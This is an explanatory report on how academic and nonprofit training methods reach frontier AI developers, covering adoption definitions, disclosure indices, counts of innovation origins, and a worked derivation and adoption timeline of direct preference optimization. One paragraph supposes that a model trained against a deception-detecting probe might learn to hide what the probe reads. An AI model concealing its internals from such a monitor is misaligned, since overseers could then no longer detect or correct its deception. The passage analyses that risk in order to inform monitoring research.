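# How methods from academia and nonprofits enter the training pipelines of frontier AI developers

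## What counts as an outside method, as adoption and as evidence of it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China trail them by some months, but they belong in this report because anyone can download and inspect their models. Part of what goes into each company's models came from universities, nonprofits and people working alone, who published it openly.

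Tracing an outside method from a paper into a commercial model is hard because companies keep much of their training secret and researchers move between universities and industry. Saying that a lab "uses" a method can also mean anything from building a whole model with it to testing it once. Interpreting the evidence therefore requires some definitions, which are hard to understand without knowing how a model is made.

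### From data to a released model

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process of setting them. The training pipeline is the sequence of steps that produces a released model: data preparation, pre-training, post-training, and the tests used to choose between versions. Few organizations describe their whole pipeline, but the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi does. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the institute, documents six models and comes with their data, code and training logs. The institute belongs to a university, so it is not a frontier developer, but its steps look much like those of the companies that publish theirs.

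The K2 team began with web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text (a token is a word or part of one). It chose the proportions by predicting how a full-scale model trained on each mix would score. Outside work can enter at this stage as a filter, a public dataset or a method for generating text. Before training starts, engineers also choose the architecture (the structure of the network) and the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network's parameters after each batch of text).

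In the next stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token. The largest K2 model, with 375 billion parameters, processed 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage. Because pre-training uses most of the computing budget, the team made its main decisions beforehand, in small experiments. An outside optimizer or architecture has to outperform the alternatives in such experiments before it is used in the full run, and switching to one halfway through would be risky.

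Many developers now end pre-training with a stage called mid-training, which keeps the same objective. In this stage, the K2 team trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and extended the length of text it can handle at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, divides training similarly in *Olmo 3* (2025), with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, 100 billion of mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to teach the model to handle long texts.

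Post-training turns the result into a model that follows instructions, reasons and behaves as intended. The K2 team used reinforcement learning to turn its largest model into five specialists, in skills such as search and tool use. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks, and whatever a checking program scores well is strengthened. The team merged the five by combining their weights, looked for what the merged model still did badly, and corrected it with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked demonstrations. DeepSeek also trains specialists first, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on its current model series. The company then trains a single new model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the new model produces, a technique called on-policy distillation. Methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, such as direct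 preference optimization (DPO) from Stanford, also apply at this stage.

Post-training is probably the easiest stage at which outsiders can get a method adopted. The post-training runs of the largest K2 model took 13.3 days, so a developer can try a new idea there without risking a whole pre-training run.

Testing goes on throughout. The K2 team used test results to steer later data and training, and checked the finished models for safety.

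### Which methods count as outside

An outside method is one first published by people working outside the developer that adopts it, whether independently or at a university, nonprofit or public body. Root mean square normalization is a clear example. Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich, then at the University of Edinburgh, published it in 2019. It keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range by dividing each vector by its root mean square, without first subtracting the mean as the older technique does. According to *K2-Horizon*, it performs about as well as the older technique with less computation and has become the default in a range of frontier models.

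Methods that one company borrows from another do not count as outside methods under this definition. DeepSeek-V4, for example, uses a modified form of hyper-connections, which widen the channel that carries information from one layer of the network to the next. Researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, developed the original. Excluding such methods understates how much developers borrow in total, but it keeps the focus on what universities, nonprofits and independent researchers contribute.

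The same example raises the question of how far back to trace a method. DeepSeek found that training with the original hyper-connections often became numerically unstable when many layers were stacked. It fixed this by requiring the matrix that mixes the channel's contents to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to one, so that the matrix cannot amplify the signal. To produce such a matrix, *DeepSeek-V4* runs twenty rounds of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, a method from 1960s mathematics that alternately rescales columns and rows. Nearly everything in a language model has an academic ancestor if traced back far enough. A workable cut-off is the first publication of the technique for neural networks, leaving aside its mathematical ingredients.

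Papers with both academic and company authors are hard to classify. For on-policy distillation, DeepSeek credits a 2024 paper by researchers at Tsinghua University and Microsoft, along with later work from the company Thinking Machines Lab. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, compared academic, industrial and mixed teams across several thousand AI papers and their code. Company researchers appeared mostly in mixed teams, which leaned toward industry in their questions and working habits and did better than other teams with both their papers and their code. Counting every mixed paper as academic would therefore overstate the universities' role, while counting it as corporate would leave that role out. Such papers are better labelled "mixed", with the employers named. If one of the authors worked at the adopting developer, the method is not an outside one for that developer.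 Hiring an author after publication does not change where the method came from, though it may well be how the method reached the developer.

The hardest case is a method that an outsider publishes while a developer is already using it privately. It still counts as an outside method because the definition depends on publication, but the paper did not lead that developer to adopt it. Outsiders cannot rule this out for closed companies. A developer's explicit credit to a paper makes influence more likely but doesn't prove it, since researchers also cite published work as a courtesy. A claim of influence needs evidence beyond being first in print, such as dates, acknowledgements or testimony from the people involved.

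### Four places to use a method

Adoption means documented use of a method by a developer at a specified stage of its work. Core training produces the model that the developer releases, so a method adopted there affects every user. Customer fine-tuning is further training of a released model on a customer's data, often as a paid service. A developer can sell fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices beside the frozen original ones, without using LoRA in its own core training. Pre-release testing covers the benchmarks and audits that a developer runs on a candidate model. In deployment monitoring, the developer watches the model once people are using it.

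If a university group published a probe that detects deception, developers could use it in several ways. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from a model's internal activations. One developer might train its model against the probe's readings, which would change the model itself, possibly for the worse if the model merely learned to hide what the probe detects. Another might run the probe before release and report the results in a safety document. A third might run it on live conversations to get alerts, without changing the model's weights. All three could truthfully say "we use it", but the probe's influence on the product, and the risk if it turns out not to work, would differ greatly.

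A benchmark counts as part of core training, rather than only testing, if its scores could have changed a decision about how the model was trained. The Allen Institute built a set of evaluations for *Olmo 3* to support decisions while it was developing the base model, and the K2 team used predicted benchmark scores to choose its data. Benchmarks used this way affect core training even if the model never trains on their questions. Running the same benchmark once on a finished model, to report a score at release, doesn't change the weights.

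### Adoption lag

Adoption lag is the time from a method's first public description to its first disclosed use by a frontier developer. It consists of the true delay, from publication to first actual use, plus any time between that use and its disclosure. A developer cannot truthfully disclose a use before it happens, so the lag is never shorter than the true delay.

The lag between a paper's publication and a developer's disclosure can be much longer than the true delay between publication and first use. Suppose a paper appears in January, a company starts pre-training with its method in June, and the technical report comes out the following February. The lag is thirteen months, but the true delay is five. The difference should be largest for pre-training methods, because the rest of the run, post-training, testing and writing-up all come between use and disclosure. A developer can add a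 post-training method weeks before release. If a developer used the method privately before the paper appeared, the true delay is negative, but the lag is still positive.

An average lag over known cases also describes only the successes, because a method that no developer ever disclosed using has no lag to include. The first developer to disclose a method is often one that publishes a lot, whether or not it was the first to use it.

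### Grades of proof

The best grade of evidence is direct proof, meaning that the developer says it uses the method, or its code or weights show it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see much of its architecture, but the finished weights do not readily reveal which optimizer produced them. For DeepSeek's use of Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, readers therefore have only the company's own statement in *DeepSeek-V4*. That statement is decent evidence because it names the method, its place in training and the papers it came from, and because a false account would mislead the many engineers who build on the release. Code and training logs like those the K2 team released are better, because outsiders can check the developer's account against them.

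A citation alone does not prove that a developer used a method. DeepSeek, for example, cites the original hyper-connections paper partly to explain why it did not use the method unchanged, which a citation count would not show.

Reported evidence comes from journalists and former staff. It is sometimes the only evidence available about a closed company, but former employees know the pipeline only as it was when they left, and a reporter may not distinguish a small trial from the training run that produced the product. Inferred evidence, which outsiders draw from a model's behavior, from timing, or from a company's hiring, is weaker still because there is nearly always another explanation, such as the company already having its own version of the method. Only direct evidence establishes adoption by itself. A method's absence from a technical report does not show whether the developer used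 it, since the developer may have rejected it, never tried it, or chosen not to mention it.

### How much developers disclose

How much direct proof exists depends on what companies choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose, using 100 one-point indicators such as whether a company discloses its training stages. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues launched it in October 2023, when ten developers averaged 37. The average rose to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40.69 in the latest edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies for that edition.

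The 17-point fall exaggerates the change. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unaltered and made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly; without them, the 2025 average is about 49. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier. When a company submits nothing, the researchers can score only what they find in public.

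Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years disclosed less in the second. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model and stopped disclosing its training stages and objectives, which someone tracing a method needs to know. Wan and colleagues found that only about half of the thirteen companies now disclose stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions, and that only IBM releases code others could use to train its model. Anthropic answered 27 of the indicators by saying that the information is proprietary. Google declined to give computing figures partly because they "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach".

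A company's total score is a poor guide to whether it reveals its training methods. The table shows total scores for six companies from the 2025 edition, along with their scores in three areas. "Model information" includes size, architecture and the other models a company built on.

| Developer | Flagship model's weights | Total, of 100 | Model information | Risks | Post-deployment monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
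| DeepSeek | open | 32 | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta | open | 31 | 75% | 20% | 29% |
| Alibaba | open | 26 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | closed | 46 | 25% | 60% | 57% |
| Google | closed | 41 | 0% | 20% | 43% |
| OpenAI | closed | 35 | 0% | 60% | 71% |

DeepSeek has a lower total than OpenAI but reveals far more about how its model is built. If a closed company and an open-weight company adopted the same optimizer, the public record would probably show only the open-weight company's adoption. Any count of outside methods in core training is therefore biased toward open-weight developers, and the bias grows whenever a closed company publishes less.

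Those developers are slightly behind the frontier. DeepSeek estimated that its own reasoning performance was about 3 to 6 months behind the leading models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the four highest-ranked models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open, and that the gap averaged about four months on another measure. Because the gap is that small, the open record is probably a fair guide to many of the basics, but it doesn't show what the closed companies do differently. It also contains little information about training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that came with its full data recipe, so an outside method for filtering or mixing text can go undetected even in a model that anyone can download.

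The evidence on testing and monitoring is skewed in the opposite direction, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much more than DeepSeek or Alibaba about the risks they test for and what they do after release. Evidence that developers use outside audits and monitoring tools will therefore come mostly from companies that say little about how they train their models.

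## Counts of where the methods in large models came from

The most direct way to measure how much outside work goes into large models is to list the methods in models whose developers described them in detail, then look up who first published each method. At least two such counts exist, from 2023 and 2025. In both counts, most of the methods came from companies, but the academic share depends heavily on what the researchers chose to count.

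### The ten largest documented models of 2023

In *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen of the research group Epoch traced 26 innovations through ten language models. They chose the models with the most training compute among those that developers had documented by June 2023, including Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Meta's OPT and LLaMA. They excluded GPT-4 because OpenAI had disclosed too little about it. For each innovation, they looked for the earliest publication, noted where its authors worked, and checked which of the ten models used the innovation. They counted each model's use of an innovation as one adoption.

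Cottier and colleagues counted 55 adoptions of Google's innovations across ten models, 19 of OpenAI's and 13 of Meta's. All ten models are now obsolete, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. It also leaves out universities, because Cottier and colleagues wanted to compare companies and dropped every innovation whose authors all worked in academia. Their example is Adam, an optimizer that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.

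The optimizer Adam is a large omission from the ranking. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), from which Cottier and colleagues drew their innovations, describes Adam and its successor AdamW as widely used. It gives PaLM as an exception, since PaLM used Adafactor, a variant of Adam that needs less memory. The ranking includes Adafactor because Google researchers developed it, but leaves out Adam, which came from academia. Excluding PaLM, Adam and AdamW could account for up to nine adoptions in the ten models, compared with 13 for all of Meta's innovations together. The public dataset behind the ranking, Epoch's *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023), includes the academic innovations and lists origins and adoptions on separate sheets, so anyone can redo the ranking with universities included.

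Adam has remained as common since. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 language models that scored highest on a widely used index. Every optimizer that the developers disclosed was a version of Adam, AdamW or Muon, and developers who use Muon still train some parameters with AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, describes AdamW as the reference for most current training pipelines.

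Other choices in the count also favored companies. Three of the 26 innovations come from the Google paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Cottier and colleagues counted the general design, its encoder-decoder form and its method of marking word positions separately. They dropped weight decay, a standard way to keep parameters small, because they could trace it back to ridge regression, a statistical method much older than deep learning. Excluding methods with old or unclear origins will tend to remove academic ones.

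Cottier and colleagues credited layer normalization to Google, although two of its three authors worked at the University of Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked at both. Epoch has since used a finer rule for classifying the teams that build AI models, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). The rule treats a team as a collaboration if at least 30% of its authors come from academia and at least 30% from industry. Layer normalization would probably be a collaboration under that rule. Cottier and colleagues acknowledged these problems and called their choices "somewhat arbitrary".

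### Academic methods in Llama and DeepSeek

The later count, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), includes academic work. It catalogues 36 pre-training innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in each series. Barnett, at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied whether limits on computing power would slow the invention of better training methods. Barnett also labelled each innovation as industrial or academic, and 7 of the 36 (19%) are academic.

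The table lists the seven and shows how long after each paper its method was first described in one of the five Llama and DeepSeek reports in Barnett's sample. The lags are differences in calendar months.

| Method | What it does | First published | First described by | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | Gives groups of threads on a graphics chip different jobs | February 2014 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 130 |
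| Byte-pair encoding | Builds tokens from frequent fragments of words | August 2015 | Meta, February 2023 | 90 |
| AdamW | Improves Adam by applying weight decay as a separate step | November 2017 | Meta, February 2023 | 63 |
| Root mean square normalization | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range | October 2019 | Meta, February 2023 | 40 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention faster and with less memory | May 2022 | Meta, February 2023 | 9 |
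| Context parallelism | Splits one long text across many processors | October 2023 | Meta, July 2024 | 9 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | Ends pre-training on a small amount of better text | May 2024 | Meta, July 2024 | 2 |

Barnett found 24 of the innovations in the Llama series and 17 in the DeepSeek series, with five in both. Six of Llama's 24 (25%) and three of DeepSeek's 17 (18%) are academic. Two of the five shared innovations, byte-pair encoding and AdamW, came from universities. The other three are the Transformer, rotary position embedding (a way to mark word positions) and ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training over many chips.

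The 19% figure understates academia's share of the methods these companies borrowed, because the 36 innovations include some that the companies invented themselves. Five of DeepSeek's 17 are its own, and Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Four of Llama's come from Meta. Excluding these nine leaves 27 innovations, of which 7 (26%) are academic.

Counts based on citations also miss some adoptions, because a method can become so standard that developers stop citing the original paper. Barnett lists root mean square normalization only for Llama, but DeepSeek uses it too, and its V3 report describes recalculating the results of these normalization steps during training to save memory. Barnett also includes work that a developer cited only as inspiration for something else, which can overstate adoption.

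The academic and industrial labels are also debatable. Barnett codes LLM.int8(), a way to run models with 8-bit numbers, as industrial, but its first author, Tim Dettmers, was a University of Washington doctoral student who did most of the work as a visitor at Facebook's AI lab. Barnett codes the annealing paper as academic, but some of its many authors worked at Apple and the Toyota Research Institute. Warp specialization came from academia, but the 2014 paper used it to simulate combustion chemistry. That paper does not count if a method's origin is its first publication for neural networks. Only seven methods on the list are labelled academic, so relabelling two or three would change the result considerably.

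Both counts trace methods back from finished models, so they include only methods that developers adopted. Barnett's 19% is the share of adopted methods that came from academia, not the share of academic methods that developers adopted, which must be far lower. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts about 3,600 papers on generative AI from six leading American universities alone between January 2020 and March 2025. Only three of Barnett's seven academic methods date from those years. Dividing three by 3,600 would not give an adoption rate, because most of the papers did not propose a way to train models and Barnett looked at just two companies. Still, even a very productive university group should expect most of its methods to go unused.

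### What the lags mean

The longest lags in the table are a poor measure of how slowly companies adopt outside methods, because neither model series existed before 2023 and any method from the 2010s would have a lag of several years. Other developers had disclosed using some of these methods much earlier. DeepMind described using root mean square normalization in its December 2021 report on Gopher, and measuring to that report shortens the method's lag from 40 months to 26. Google's Transformer paper used byte-pair encoding in June 2017, 22 months after that method was published. Warp specialization took almost eleven years because it is a general programming technique that DeepSeek happened to need for moving data between chips.

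The two-month lag for annealing is almost certainly too short for the academic paper to have influenced Meta, which would have had to read it, test the idea, train a very large model with it and write up the results in that time. Meta probably developed the practice independently and cited the paper as similar work.

The remaining two methods, FlashAttention and context parallelism, each had a lag of nine months, though the true delay before first use was even shorter. Barnett classes both as more efficient ways to do mathematically equivalent calculations. An engineer can check such a method against the slower version in an afternoon, without training a model to find out whether it hurts quality. This probably helps explain the quick adoption, although two cases are weak evidence.

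### The cost of developing a method

Barnett estimated the computation used in the experiments in each innovation's original paper. About half of the 36 innovations needed no more than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model, GPT-2. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips, the number in a single server.

The academic methods are concentrated among the innovations that took less compute. Of the 36 innovations, 18 took fewer than 10²¹ operations, including nine for which Barnett calls the amount negligible. Academics produced six of these 18 but only one of the other 18, annealing. This fits the explanation that universities contribute where they can afford the experiments, though the sample is too small to establish it.

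Some methods need little computation but a lot of hardware. To test a new way to divide work among chips, engineers may need to run a model for only a few steps, but they need the chips to run it on. Barnett estimates that the context parallelism paper used hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s, whereas the AdamW experiments needed less than one. Context parallelism is the only one of the nine innovations for distributing training over many chips that came from academia. A university group without access to a large cluster is poorly placed to develop such methods.

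These estimates cover only reported experiments. They leave out failed attempts and the later, often much larger tests of whether a method still works at scale. Developers can pay for the later tests, so an outside group's share of the work may be fairly cheap. The group has to show enough promise in small models for a company to try the method in larger ones.

Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of computation, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computing performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments nearly doubled annually. Barnett calculates that if the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will need 10²⁴ operations, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Few university groups have that much hardware. The older methods in the table are evidence that a poorly funded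 group could once change how everyone trains models, but they are weaker evidence of what such a group can do now.

### Weighing methods by what they contributed

A count of methods gives AdamW and a small change to a tokenizer the same weight. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much individual methods contribute. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They then replaced modern components of a small Transformer with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well. Most components changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their combined effect was smaller than the product of their separate effects because the improvements overlapped.

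Two changes had much larger effects because their benefits grew with the size of the training run. The first was the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, older networks that process text one token at a time. The second was a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling after the DeepMind model that demonstrated it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these two changes, both from companies, account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The other 12% comes from all the remaining innovations they included, both academic and corporate.

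The academic contribution looks smaller on this measure than in Barnett's count, but there are good reasons to distrust the exact split. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, over ten thousand times fewer than the largest Llama 3, so the 88% rests on a long extrapolation. The measure also covers only reductions in the number of operations, which excludes FlashAttention because it makes the same calculation run faster. Crediting the whole gain from the Transformer to Google also ignores its dependence on attention, a mechanism that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced for translation in 2014, when Cho and Bengio were at the University of Montreal.

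Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, approached the question statistically. They collected benchmark scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after a correction for guessing. The left side converts the score into log-odds, which rise more steadily with compute than the score does. The variable c is training compute, which the researchers approximated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The term δ depends on when the model came out, ν depends on who developed it, and ε is what remains unexplained for that model.

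Mertens and colleagues call δ shared progress. For the same compute and developer, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Ten times more compute raised log-odds by 0.79, so a developer would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to get the same improvement from compute alone. This is the study's main estimate of shared progress.

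The equation behind the 7.5-fold gain doesn't distinguish methods by where they came from, so the gain doesn't measure the contribution of open research. A method from Google that every developer copied raises δ just as much as one from Stanford. Anything else that made later models better across the board also raises δ, such as cleaner data, staff moving between companies, or training on the outputs of stronger models.

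Outside methods can also affect the other terms. If only one company adopted a university's method, the benefit would appear in that company's ν. Nearly everyone was using AdamW and byte-pair encoding before the first period began, so their benefits are part of the starting point and do not count as progress. Software such as FlashAttention and ZeRO makes larger training runs affordable, which appears in the equation as more compute. The 7.5-fold gain is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what outsiders contributed.

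The estimate also varies a lot with the sample. Mertens and colleagues report coefficients for 122 models from major developers. The same calculation with those coefficients gives only about a 2-fold gain, and the underlying coefficient is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For the half of those models with the most compute, the gain is roughly 50-fold.

The study's finding that compute explained 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier is more robust. The best model of the last period, GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best of the first, Llama 2 70B, a far larger factor than any of the estimated gains from shared methods. The compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, but scaling remained dominant when the researchers left those models out. The study excluded reasoning models, so its results provide little evidence about the reinforcement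 learning methods that have since become central to post-training.

If compute explains most of the difference between the best models and the rest, outside methods are unlikely to put one developer ahead of another. Anyone can use a published method, so it tends to improve every developer's models. It can therefore be valuable to the field even if it explains little of the difference between companies.

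### Counts of safety research

These studies cover little safety work. Cottier and colleagues' list includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its behavior, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published that method. Barnett left out post-training. Both studies trace mostly pre-training methods from papers into models, and no published count seems to do the same for safety methods. The existing counts of safety work are of papers and citations.

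A September 2026 analysis covered 521 papers and posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025, drawn from yearly reviews of the field. Frontier developers contributed to 36.3% of those with known affiliations, and to 52.0% of the highly cited ones (roughly the top quarter by citations per year). People outside these companies produced the rest on their own. Joint papers count toward the companies' share, even if most of their authors came from universities.

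Outsiders' lack of access to the most capable models explains only part of this gap. The same analysis used a language model to rate how far each contribution depended on such access. Of the 477 contributions it could score, it rated only 2.7% as requiring frontier capabilities for their central result. The figure was 7.3% among highly cited papers. These scores are rough, but a prompt that favored finding such dependence raised the share to only 5% in a sample of 100.

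Strauss and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The universities contributed to about twice as many papers as the companies (795 against 383). But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the universities, even after the researchers divided credit for joint papers according to each institution's share of the authors. The companies' citations came largely from work on alignment and testing.

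The sample is poorly suited to measuring outside influence because it includes no nonprofits, which do much of the independent work on AI safety. The researchers note that they also appear to have missed OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, so including it would have widened the companies' lead considerably.

Citations are weak evidence of adoption. They come mainly from other researchers, who may cite a company's paper because it describes a famous product. A developer can also use a method from a paper that hardly anyone has cited. Strauss and colleagues point out that citation totals do not measure originality, and that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies later refine. A high citation count for a company's alignment papers may therefore obscure the academic origin of their ideas, as Google's credit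 for the Transformer does.

The existing counts don't give an adoption rate. To estimate one, researchers could list all the safety methods that outsiders published in a given year, including the obscure ones, and look for each in developers' technical reports and system cards. The estimate would cover only the uses that developers disclose.

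## Direct preference optimization: from a Stanford paper to production models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. Six researchers at Stanford published it in May 2023, and by July 2024 Meta had used it on a model with 405 billion parameters. Barnett's count of academic methods excludes DPO because it belongs to post-training, but its adoption is more clearly documented than that of most outside methods. DPO was appealing largely because the older procedure was laborious.

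### Preference training with a reward model and PPO

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes use of this, usually in three steps, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing their alternative. Engineers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on good demonstrations. They then have it write two answers to each of many prompts, ask people to mark the better one, and use these labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It makes the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

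P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made.

In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. PPO limits how much a single update can change the model. Engineers also subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts from its starting point. Without this penalty, the model could find bad answers that score well, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. The model could also settle on a few high-scoring answers and repeat them.

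PPO normally involves four networks: the language model, the reward model, the frozen copy needed for the drift penalty, and a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that engineers use the reward model to train both the language model and the value function. The language model also has to generate text throughout training, which is slow. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) adds that PPO training is often unstable. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI said in a Stanford lecture, *Life after DPO* (2024), that a 70-billion-parameter model and a reward model of the same size barely fit on a 512-core system of Google's TPU v3 chips.

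### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single loss function can replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Write x for a prompt and y for an answer. The model in training gives the answer a probability π(y|x), and the frozen starting model, called the reference model, gives it π₀(y|x). The older procedure tries to maximize

average of [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

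over the prompts and over the answers the model writes. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference. The constant β sets the price of moving.

The next step is to find the best possible model for this objective. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of

ln( π(y|x) / [π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β)] )

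This would itself be a KL divergence if the values in square brackets added up to one over all possible answers. They generally don't, so one divides them by their sum, Z(x). That changes the objective only by a term that doesn't depend on the model. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best model is

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

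In words, the best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales. Earlier researchers knew this formula but could do little with it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. The Stanford group's idea was to solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Write y₊ for the better answer, y₋ for the worse one, and put the model in training in place of the best model:

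P(y₊ preferred) = σ( β [ ln( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − ln( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

loss = −ln P(y₊ preferred)

This loss is easy to compute. An engineer runs both answers through the model and its frozen copy, gets four probabilities and uses them to adjust the weights. Training requires no separate reward model, and the model doesn't have to generate new text.

In a hypothetical pair with β = 0.1, the better answer has a log-ratio of +2, so the model now gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The worse answer has a log-ratio of −1, so its probability is about 0.37 times the reference model's. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. The preference probability is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −ln 0.574 = 0.554. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the preference probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693. Because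 β is small, a twentyfold shift in the relative odds of the two answers moved the preference probability only from 50% to 57%.

The strength of the next push on this pair is proportional to 1 − 0.574 = 0.426. Pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order get a stronger push. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

DPO and PPO have the same ideal solution under these assumptions, but one may get closer to it than the other in practice. PPO learns from answers the model generates during training, while DPO learns only from answers already in the dataset. Most of the later debate about the two methods concerns this difference.

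### From the paper to commercial models

The table dates the main steps from developers' own documents, with lags in calendar months.

| Disclosed | Model or service | Trained by | Where DPO was used | Months after the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Zephyr-7B | Hugging Face | Demonstration model | 5 |
| November 2023 | Tülu 2 70B | Allen Institute for AI | Research model | 6 |
| January 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Mistral AI | Core training | 8 |
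| July 2024 | Llama 3 405B | Meta | Core training | 14 |
| December 2024 | Preference fine-tuning for GPT-4o | OpenAI | Customer fine-tuning | 19 |

The Stanford group's results were promising but small in scale. In the main comparison, the group trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared its summaries with ones written by people. The DPO model won about 61% of the time and the PPO model 57%. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of its comparisons with human summaries and PPO 26%. For dialogue, the group tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or setting that made it better than the pre-trained model they had used as the starting point for DPO. They instead compared DPO with choosing the best of 128 answers.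 A company training models ten or more times larger had little reason to drop PPO on this evidence alone.

More than four months passed before a notable DPO model appeared. Lambert writes in the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that people needed that time to find suitable data and settings, in particular a surprisingly low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

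Zephyr, a model from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, changed this. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on about 200,000 dialogues. They then applied DPO using UltraFeedback, a public dataset with 64,000 prompts and four answers to each. GPT-4 had rated all the answers, so they needed no human labels. They took the top-rated answer as the better one and picked one of the other three at random as the worse one. Their learning rate for DPO was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of their rate for supervised fine-tuning. Their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 chips.

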